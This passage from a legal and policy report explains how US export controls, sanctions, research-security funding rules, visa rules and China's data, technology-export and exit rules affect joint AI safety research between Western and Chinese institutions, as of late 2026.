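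Shared equipment is more likely to need a licence. An American who ships a server to a listed university is exporting an item, whatever research the university plans to use it for. Under Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, the laboratory reviews whether a visitor will use technology subject to the regulations or join a project that isn't fundamental research. It applies the same review to guest lectures and to postdoctoral researchers paid by a listed entity.

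Universities have reported few violations. BIS received at least nine university disclosures of possibly illegal exports to listed entities in ten years, some involving genetic material, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Disclosure is voluntary, so the true number could be higher, but these reports are not evidence that joint papers are a common source of violations.

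### The SDN list and the Berman Amendment

The SDN list forbids far more. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and may not provide that party with services. The same applies to any organisation at least half owned by listed parties. Sanctions contain no general exclusion for fundamental research, so they apply even when the research is harmless or open. Lending equipment to a listed institute, or paying for its delegation to visit, would require a licence from OFAC.

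A scientist who works for a listed institute isn't automatically listed. But an American who helps with the institute's project may be providing a service to the institute, even if they speak only to the scientist.

Published work has special protection. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, trade in informational materials such as books, films and recordings. Congress extended the amendment in 1994 to cover information in any format or medium.

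OFAC has read the amendment as protecting only works that already exist in full. It treats help with creating or substantially rewriting a new work as a service. In 2003 it told IEEE that the society needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. IEEE objected, and in April 2004 OFAC accepted that the society's peer review and copy-editing were exempt. Publishers and writers' groups sued that autumn over the remaining restrictions. In December OFAC issued general licences, which allowed publishing with people in Cuba, Iran and Sudan without individual applications.

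The publishing licences allow Americans to co-write, edit and market books and articles with authors in the countries concerned. They exclude the sanctioned governments, but not academic and research institutions. Each licence applies only to the sanctions on a particular country, so an American cannot assume that one covers a Chinese laboratory that the Treasury has listed for, say, helping to spread weapons technology. A journal that reviews and prints a finished paper from such a laboratory has a strong claim to protection under the Berman Amendment. An American who writes a new paper with the laboratory has a much weaker claim and should ask OFAC first.

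The Berman Amendment does not limit export controls, which are authorized by a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act has no equivalent provision, according to the Harvard Law Review. A researcher who shares unpublished technology with an Entity List university must therefore rely on the exclusions in the export control regulations.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

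In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The entry did not apply to weights that developers had published.

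The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The provisions removed included the entry for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Since the rescission of the general rule, a university that trains its own model can usually share the weights with an unlisted Chinese partner without a licence, whether or not it publishes them. It would need a licence to send unpublished weights to a university whose Entity List entry covers all items. BIS can also still restrict a particular model without warning by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a specific export.

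### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, narrows that freedom by regulating the chips. It calls them "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to entities headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms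 embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is, and even if the customer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

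Few academic safety projects would lend a partner that much. And the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. A professor in California who gives a Chinese co-author an account on the campus cluster has exported no chips, and the older advice on remote computing still appears to cover the arrangement. The professor must still check the SDN list and make sure the account gives no access to controlled code.

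The rule may affect small research users indirectly. The threshold applies to a whole data centre, or to several that operate as one, so a cloud company may have to count a Chinese university's modest use together with its commercial customers' use, and might find it simpler to refuse the university. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, but mentions no exemption for research in its summary of the rule. It is also unclear how the rule treats universities, since BIS sometimes refers to "companies" and sometimes to an "entity". Universities and non-profits can ask for clarification until the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

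The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception, subject to reporting, for organisations headquartered in the United States. A neutral country is an attractive place for Americans and Chinese to test a model together, and Singapore is an obvious candidate. A Singaporean university that wanted to buy advanced chips for such tests would now need its supplier to get a licence. Chips for a joint laboratory with a Chinese parent organisation would also need one, because BIS has required a licence since November 2023 for advanced chips sent to Chinese-headquartered entities anywhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement.

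### The affiliates rule

The Entity List ordinarily covers only the organisations it names, but in September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the rule also covers listed entities' foreign branches, and that a large minority stake or overlapping board members should prompt further checks.

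BIS suspended the rule for a year that November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the rule returns, an American non-profit could no longer rely on searching the list for a partner's name. Before sharing private test code with a Chinese start-up, for example, it would have to find out whether a listed university owned half of the company. Small organisations may be unable to find this out, especially when the shareholders are themselves owned by others. A joint paper would still be allowed, because affiliates would face the same restrictions as their listed owners, and those restrictions do not cover fundamental research.

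### European and British rules

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 and Britain's Export Control Order 2008 can also require a licence to send listed technology abroad by email or read it out over the telephone. But neither the EU nor the UK has a general deemed export rule, so a researcher in Paris or Oxford can normally explain a method to a Chinese visitor without an export licence. Special rules apply to help with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses.

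European researchers have less freedom before publication than American ones. European rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", defined as work to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles that is not primarily directed towards a practical aim. Much AI safety research has a practical aim, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests, so it fits the American exclusion better than the European one.

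In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending *Science* a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations would have let an American author send an unclassified manuscript to the journal without a licence. Fouchier's paper concerned a listed virus, whereas most AI safety methods are not on the European or British control lists. A paper on how models can help people make biological weapons could still raise the same licensing problem.

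### Six common activities

The table shows roughly how the rules apply, as of December 2026, to an American university or non-profit with a Chinese partner. It leaves out Chinese rules on data, technology exports and researchers' travel. "Licensed" means the activity needs a licence. The Entity List column assumes an entry that covers all items subject to the regulations.

| Activity | Partner on neither list | Partner on the Entity List | Partner on the SDN list |
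|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper for open publication | Free | Free | Conditional: finished works have protection, but new joint work may need a licence |
| Talk at an open conference | Free | Free | Conditional: the organiser may not provide paid travel or other services |
| Sharing test code that will stay private | Conditional: depends on the code's classification and use | Licensed | Licensed |
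| Sharing unpublished weights | Conditional: usually free since the 2025 rule ended, unless BIS has sent a letter | Licensed | Licensed |
| Hosting a visitor | Conditional: depends on what the visitor will see | Conditional: free if the visit is limited to fundamental research and public information | Licensed |
| Lending computing power | Conditional: an account on an American cluster is usually free, but shipping advanced chips needs a licence | Conditional: an account may be free if it gives no access to controlled software or technology | Licensed |

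## Research security and visa rules in the United States and allied countries

Research security rules work mainly through conditions on government funding. To receive it, researchers must disclose their foreign ties and, increasingly, have none with certain institutions. An American researcher can therefore lose a grant over a joint paper that export law permits. Visa rules determine which foreign researchers can visit.

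### What American researchers must disclose

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on 14 January 2021, days before his first term ended, and the Biden administration kept it. The memorandum required every federal agency that funds research to strengthen and standardise its disclosure rules. Researchers usually submit these disclosures to the funding agency through their university.

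Applicants must declare academic and professional posts, even unpaid, part-time or voluntary ones, according to Old Dominion University's *National Security Presidential Memoranda*. They must also declare other research support, including equipment or staff that someone else pays for. A safety researcher who writes an unfunded paper with a colleague in Beijing has no support to declare, but would have to declare an honorary post at the colleague's university. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American computer science, also asks applicants to list recent co-authors so it can avoid choosing them as reviewers.

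Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding for two consecutive years must certify that they run a research security programme, as Binghamton University's *Research Security* explains. These programmes cover staff training, foreign travel and cybersecurity.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded research projects. These programmes, typically sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, reward scientists for acts such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The act does not restrict ordinary conference talks, publications or open international projects. Leaders of recent NSF projects must certify every year that they do not belong to such a programme, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent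 Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. Universities must also report to NSF any gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from those four countries.

All of these duties depend on federal money. A non-profit safety group that lives on private donations has nothing to disclose under them.

### The China Initiative

Prosecutors were treating undisclosed ties as crimes before NSPM-33. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, hacking and covert influence by the Chinese state. One stated aim was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", including university researchers, whom China might recruit to pass on technology.

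Some of its cases concerned espionage. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. Other cases involved trade secrets, illegal exports or unregistered agents. The "research integrity" cases were the most disputed. In these, prosecutors charged academics with lying about Chinese ties on grant, tax or other official forms, usually without alleging that they had passed on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. That December a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his paid links to a Chinese university and talent programme. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after learning that his funder had not required him to disclose the ties at issue.

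In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 such cases. Only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft, and nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but he thought grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. The department continued to prosecute espionage and left more cases of undisclosed ties to the funding agencies.

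### From risk reviews to bans

For a few years, the funders weighed risks case by case. From 2023, the Defense Department compared applicants' foreign funding, posts and patents against a published matrix, and could ask a researcher to give up a foreign post instead of rejecting the project. NSF began a similar review, called TRUST, in 2024, starting with quantum research and planning to extend it to other key technologies, which include AI.

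In 2026 both agencies began imposing bans. NSF announced on 8 July that its money could no longer support research with institutions on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, adds that senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed institution or receive research support from one. As announced, though, the ban on joint work covers only research that the NSF award pays for, so a professor could apparently still write a privately funded safety paper with a colleague at a listed university.

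The announcement does not define "research collaboration". Steptoe warns that the term might include joint publications, data sharing and visiting scholars. It also warns that a university that recklessly makes a false certification could face penalties under the False Claims Act. This risk gives university administrators a strong reason to read the term broadly.

It is also unclear how many partners the ban would exclude. The magazine *Science*, quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reported that it would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. Yet Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist with NSF funding, said that the similar White House proposal would not have affected his existing Chinese partnerships because none of the institutions was deemed unacceptable, though he added that this "may well change". The Pentagon had by then extended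 its own list to some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. A partner who is acceptable when a project starts may therefore become unacceptable before it ends.

NSF expected to start the ban alongside its updated financial assistance guidance during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, according to USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026).

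The Pentagon has gone further, ordering 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. On 19 October it announced that the audits had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese "entities of concern", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). In its statement, the committee does not identify the fields involved or allege that any of these collaborations had leaked anything.

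### What Congress has and has not passed

Congress has twice considered making such bans permanent and government-wide. The House included the SAFE Research Act in its defence bill for 2026. According to the University of Washington, the act would have barred every federal research agency from supporting people who collaborated with "foreign adversaries" or had done so in the previous five years. The Senate's version did not include the act, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the law extended a milder provision for a year. That provision discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions but allows waivers.

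In May 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a successor, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. It would forbid using federal research money to collaborate with a listed institution or "an individual associated with" one. It defines collaboration, which NSF left vague, to include co-authorship, data sharing, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students. An agency head could waive the ban for work that is essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose and could not reasonably be done another way. A joint test of a dangerous AI capability might qualify, but the agency would have to justify each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

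Moolenaar also offered the text as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The full Senate had not passed its version by mid-October, and on 19 October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act. The ban was not law at that point, but negotiators could still add it to the final defence bill.

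In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for all federal grants, using as a model the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reported nearly 500,000 public comments and said a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 of them found at least 88% opposed. The rules also covered many other matters, including the power of political appointees over grants, so the figure does not measure opposition to the China provisions alone. Congress froze the proposal in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. The freeze expires on 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). The freeze may also be delaying NSF's ban, if that ban has to wait for the new grant rules.

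### Advice in Britain, a list in Canada, principles in the EU

The British government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021 to give universities confidential advice on the security risks of particular partners and projects. Researchers normally contact it through their university. The team cannot approve or forbid a project, so the university decides whether to go ahead, even when the advice is discouraging.

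Under a policy that took effect in May 2024, Canada's federal granting councils will not fund research that advances a listed sensitive technology if anyone working on the grant is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed institution. The government listed about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran because of their links to military or state security bodies. Researchers must attest to the funder that they have no such tie. Only current ties count, so a scientist who has left a listed university is eligible.

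AI and machine learning are on the Canadian technology list, but the policy does not cover projects that only use a listed technology without advancing it. This makes it unclear whether the policy covers much of AI safety research. A new method for reading a model's inner workings probably advances machine learning, even if its purpose is to make the model safer, while a study of how people respond to chatbots probably doesn't.

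In May 2024, the Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation on research security. It asked member states to set up advice services, and asked funders and universities to consider the field, the partner and the partner's country before a project begins. The Council named no country as a threat and warned against discrimination. For sensitive fields, it relied on the European Commission's 2023 list of critical technologies, which places AI among the four most sensitive. Because the recommendation is not binding, a researcher in Paris may face different checks from one in Amsterdam.

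### Who may enter

Proclamation 10043, which Trump issued in May 2020 and later presidents left in place, is the main American entry rule aimed at Chinese researchers. It bars Chinese citizens from student and exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ever been funded by, worked for, studied at or done research for an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology serves the armed forces. The government has not published a full list of these institutions. The proclamation exempts fields that the State Department decides would not contribute to the strategy. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year.

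The government added to the uncertainty in 2025. On 28 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those studying in unspecified "critical fields". In June the State Department told student and exchange applicants to make their social media accounts public for vetting. But in August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. His separate entry ban covers Iranians. He expanded it from 1 January 2026 but did not add China or Russia.

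In Britain, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires most foreign citizens to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they do postgraduate research in certain fields, including computer science and AI. Citizens of the United States, EU countries and a few other allies are exempt. The scheme began in 2007 to stop the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to visiting researchers in 2021.

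None of these rules singles out AI safety, either as sensitive or as exempt:

| Rule | Is AI named as sensitive? | What brings the rule into play |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33 | No, it covers all fields | Federal funding |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Yes, but its disclosure duties cover all fields | Federal funding |
| NSF's planned ban | No, it covers all fields | A partner on a restricted list |
| Proclamation 10043 | No | A tie to a Chinese institution that supports military-civil fusion |
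| UK advice team | No separate list, though British investment screening law names AI | A university's request |
| ATAS | Yes | The visitor's citizenship and subject |
| Canadian policy | Yes | A listed technology together with a listed institution |
| EU recommendation | Yes, through the 2023 list | Whatever each country or university adopts |

### One student, two applications

Suppose a doctoral student at a Chinese state university wants to spend six months with a group that studies how language models represent false statements. A Chinese government scholarship would cover her living costs.

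An American university would first check whether the visiting researcher's institution is on the restricted-party lists. If it is not listed and the group has federal money, the professor would still have to tell the funder that an outside body is paying for someone to work in the laboratory. The university would also check whether anything she would see there required an export licence.

If her institution is on a list, the outcome depends on who funds the group. NSF's announced ban covers employees of listed institutions, and a doctoral student may not be one. But her supervisor in China is an employee, and a joint paper with him would look much like a collaboration with the institution. The SIRA Act would almost certainly cover her, since it names both visiting scholars and people "associated with" listed institutions. A group with only private funding could still invite her, though a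 small non-profit would probably need an approved exchange organisation to sponsor her visa.

She would then apply for an exchange visa, set her social media accounts to public and attend an interview. The consular officer would ask where she had studied and who was paying. A master's degree from a university with military links could lead to refusal under Proclamation 10043, even if she had since moved to a university without such links. The officer might also refer her application for further security checks, which have no fixed deadline, and a three-month delay can be as bad as a refusal for a six-month visit.

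In Britain the host university would make its own checks and might consult the advice team. She would then apply for an ATAS certificate, describing her project and listing her past studies, publications and funding. The application is free but takes weeks, or longer in the busy months before the academic year. The certificate covers a specific project, so a substantial change of topic could require a new one. Once she had the certificate, she could normally come as a visitor, because British rules let students enrolled abroad do up to six months of research at a university. If her host were a non-profit outside the university system, she would need a different visa route.

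Her chances in the United States therefore depend heavily on where she has studied and who funds her hosts. British officials can also consider her background, but they judge it together with what she plans to do. For either country, she may need her own university's permission to go, because China restricts some researchers' travel.

### Theft, delay and discrimination

The security case rests on real incidents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while involved with Chinese technology firms. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago as a graduate student, gathered background information on engineers whom Chinese intelligence might recruit, and received an eight-year sentence in 2023. Moolenaar argues that "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's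 military ambitions". CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* found that American universities had also taken millions of dollars from foreign organisations on government watch lists.

These incidents justify some of the rules better than others. Ding was a company employee, so no grant condition would have applied to him. Ji's case supports screening visitors, but his activities did not involve writing joint papers. A payment from a listed organisation does not prove that the recipient sent anything secret in return. The case for banning open research with listed universities has to rest on a broader claim, that even published work builds the skills of institutions that serve China's armed forces. That claim is plausible for research on radar or missile materials, but it is harder to apply to a method for detecting deception in a chatbot, which the same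 institutions could read about online.

Critics also object that the rules are vague. The Asian American Scholar Forum said in *Victory for American Research* (2025) that the SAFE Research Act never clearly defined "affiliation" and so invited biased enforcement. Proclamation 10043 is open to a similar complaint because applicants cannot look up which institutions disqualify them.

Restricting listed institutions is fairer in principle than suspecting people because of their nationality. In practice, an American rule that excluded most leading Chinese universities would mainly affect Chinese scientists and the Chinese American colleagues who work with them most. Individual review avoids some of that unfairness, but it takes time and staff. According to AIP, two associations of American universities told Congress in a 2025 letter that agencies were losing many of the people who carry out research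 security policy. The associations also defended project-by-project reviews, saying these let Americans keep working in fields where China is ahead.

Kivelson calls theft "a nonissue" for most university science, since Stanford forbids classified research and most forms of proprietary research on campus and publishes its results. His argument works well for a safety group that studies open-weight models, but less well for one that studies an unreleased model lent by a company, because a visitor there could gain access to something nobody intends to publish.

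## Chinese rules on data, technology exports and researchers' travel

Chinese researchers must follow China's own rules even when their foreign partners have passed every American or British check. These rules control which data and technology may leave the country, which foreign groups may fund or host a meeting there, and which citizens may travel. Most of them are in published laws, but the broadest reported limits on AI researchers' travel come from unpublished government instructions, which outsiders know about mainly through journalists' anonymous sources.

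### Data that leaves the country

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and its 2021 laws on data security and personal information govern sending data abroad. Letting someone abroad view data stored in China counts as sending it, even through a shared online folder. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces most of the rules.

The rules concern personal information and "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked. Almost anything could fit the second definition. In March 2024 the CAC made it more manageable: senders need not declare data as important unless the authorities have told them that it is, or have published a category that includes it. The CAC also exempted data from academic cooperation that contains neither personal information nor important data. Otherwise, the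 requirements depend mostly on how many people's information the sender has exported since 1 January:

| What leaves China | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No filing |
| Ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or a certificate |
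| Anything above those numbers, or any important data | A security assessment by the CAC |

Sensitive information includes details of people's health, religion and finances. Even when no filing is required, a sender that relies on people's consent must tell them who will receive their information and get separate consent for the transfer. Under 2018 State Council rules, scientists with government funding must also give their institution their data before they submit it to a foreign journal.

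A recent investigation suggests that the regulator takes the data in chatbot conversations seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September 2026 that the CAC was investigating two Chinese AI companies after the American company Anthropic alleged that they were routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives, out of concern that military, police and corporate data had reached an American firm, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社). The case concerns commercial services, but a safety group that wants to send real users' conversations abroad should expect similar questions.

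### The export catalogue

The Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry publish a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The prohibited part, as translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), names no AI technology, but it covers security technology that involves state secrets.

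The ministry added AI technologies to the restricted part of the catalogue in August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. The additions included speech and text recognition and personalised recommendation (Taipei Times, 2020). The original entry on "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" included "interactive understanding technology", which could have covered almost any chatbot. A draft of December 2022 narrowed the entry to Chinese and minority languages (Akin Gump, *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs*, 2022). The ministries adopted that limit in December 2023 and cut the whole catalogue from 164 items to 134 (Covington, *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2023).

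The 2025 version restricts these AI technologies:

- speech recognition and speech synthesis specialised for Chinese or minority languages
- AI interactive interfaces specialised for those languages
- high-scoring machine translation from Chinese
- automatic marking of exam papers in those languages
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis

The list does not mention interpretability, evaluations or model weights. The entries most likely to affect safety researchers are those on cybersecurity, which restrict "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" and technology for compiling and injecting malicious code. Tests of whether a model can hack may contain both.

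An exporter of restricted technology applies to the provincial commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to decide whether substantive negotiations may begin. The exporter then needs a licence for the signed contract. This procedure suits a sale better than a research project, where partners usually exchange technical ideas before they agree on anything. The regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", and it is unclear whether unpaid academic exchange counts.

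China controls dual-use items under separate rules, which replaced earlier ones on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods and technologies. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* translates them. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, a Chinese citizen or organisation that gives a controlled item to a foreigner is exporting it, even inside China, much as in an American deemed export. The law has no general equivalent of the American fundamental research exclusion.

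Since July 2026, China has also barred investors from using outbound investment to transfer controlled technology or data. Sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders can count as a transfer, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*. A Chinese company that opened a safety laboratory in Singapore would therefore have to check what its engineers taught there. The rule would not apply to a university professor with no investment abroad.

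### Espionage and foreign hosts

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. Stealing them, or illegally providing them to a foreign organisation, can count as espionage even if the organisation isn't a spy agency. The law doesn't define national interests, so a scientist can't look up which facts about a Chinese model are related to them. Chinese officials say that people who obey the law have nothing to fear.

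A foreign group that wants to hold a dialogue in China must also consider the law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017. The police administer the law, which covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland. The group must either register an office, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or work through a Chinese partner, such as a university or public institution. The partner obtains any approvals and files the activity with the police at least 15 days ahead. A filing lasts up to a year. Without an office or a filing, the group may not fund someone else to hold the meeting for it, and Chinese organisations may not accept its money to do so.

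The law leaves other rules to govern exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutes in natural science and engineering. A British university could therefore run an interpretability workshop with a Chinese one without this filing, but a policy think tank would probably have to file. The think tank could avoid the filing by holding the meeting in Singapore, but its Chinese guests would then have to travel.

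The State Council's new border rules, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), place more responsibility on hosts in China by making anyone who issues a letter of invitation accountable for its truthfulness. The authorities can also refuse entry to foreigners on China's countermeasures lists, which may affect former officials who want to attend a dialogue.

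### Written rules on leaving China

The same border rules, in force since 15 September 2026, let the Commerce Ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans on some other grounds last six months to three years, but this one has no fixed limit, as DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out. The deciding authority must give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

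Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the rule requires a violation, so officials can't use it against people merely for their occupation or employer. They still advise AI research staff to check before a trip whether what they know is controlled, and to keep a record of the check. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the power by 6 November.

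Older laws give officials more discretion and let them stop people from leaving China even if those people have broken no rule. The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 permits an exit ban on anyone whom central departments think might endanger national security or interests. The revised Counter-Espionage Law permits a similar ban on people who might do serious harm after they leave.

### What journalists have reported

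The reported instructions go further than the September rule and began earlier. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were advising leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. The officials feared travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as leverage in negotiations. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the advice was a warning, not a ban.

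Some companies then took staff passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first such controls, at DeepSeek, to early 2026, but the press reported DeepSeek staff handing in passports as early as March 2025. An employer that holds an engineer's passport prevents them from flying abroad, but Song and Guan distinguish this from an exit ban, which only a competent authority can impose and border officers enforce.

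In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans, and no official guidance explained who the new rule covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. On 28 September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, summarised that report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk and noted that it did not describe a blanket ban.

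The best-known case concerns Manus, an AI start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them not to leave the country. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The founders could still travel within China, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026). In April the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

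None of these reports is about someone being stopped on the way to a safety meeting. The Manus case was a dispute about the sale of a company, and the approval system may approve many trips. But the people the system reportedly covers include those who know most about how China's leading models behave, and a foreign organiser can't find out in advance whether a given guest is covered.

### Sharing a test set and its logs

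Suppose a group at a state university in Shanghai has written 3,000 questions in Chinese that test whether AI models give dangerous help. It wants to send them to a university in London, along with logs of how several Chinese open-weight models answered. The group generated most of the logs with scripts, and the rest come from 500 volunteers who chatted with the models.

The university would first check the package for state secrets, particularly if a military or government body had paid for the work. The questions and scripted logs should then qualify for the academic exemption from data filing, as long as they contain no important data. The logs from the 500 volunteers fall far below the 100,000-person threshold, but that threshold covers only ordinary personal information. If even one volunteer told the chatbot about an illness, the group would need a standard contract or a certificate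 to send that conversation in identifiable form. The group would do better to anonymise the volunteers' logs thoroughly or leave them out.

Most of the questions should need no export licence. A question about breaking into a computer hardly counts as hacking technology, but the working attack code that testers use to check the answer might. If a model found a real, unpublished flaw in someone's software, rules from 2021 would bar the group from sending the details to anyone abroad except the software's maker. Questions about weapons would need checking against the dual-use list. The scoring program is also worth checking, because it marks written Chinese automatically and the catalogue restricts exam-marking technology. That entry is presumably aimed at schools, although its wording doesn't mention them.

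The group could therefore send the harmless questions and scripted logs fairly soon. It could hold back the attack code and weapons material, or ask the commerce authorities about them. Publishing everything could resolve many similar doubts for an American group, but it gives a Chinese group less certainty because the catalogue has no exemption for published technology.

A routine exchange could also begin to look like gathering information related to national security if the London partner asked which models Chinese ministries used and how those models had failed. A member of the group who wanted to present the results in London would need her university's permission to travel.

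### Openness alongside control

China's AI industry is in some ways more open than America's. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which foreign researchers can test. DeepSeek described the training of its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025 and included safety tests. A Chinese standards committee issued a national AI safety governance framework in 2024 and revised it a year later. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models.

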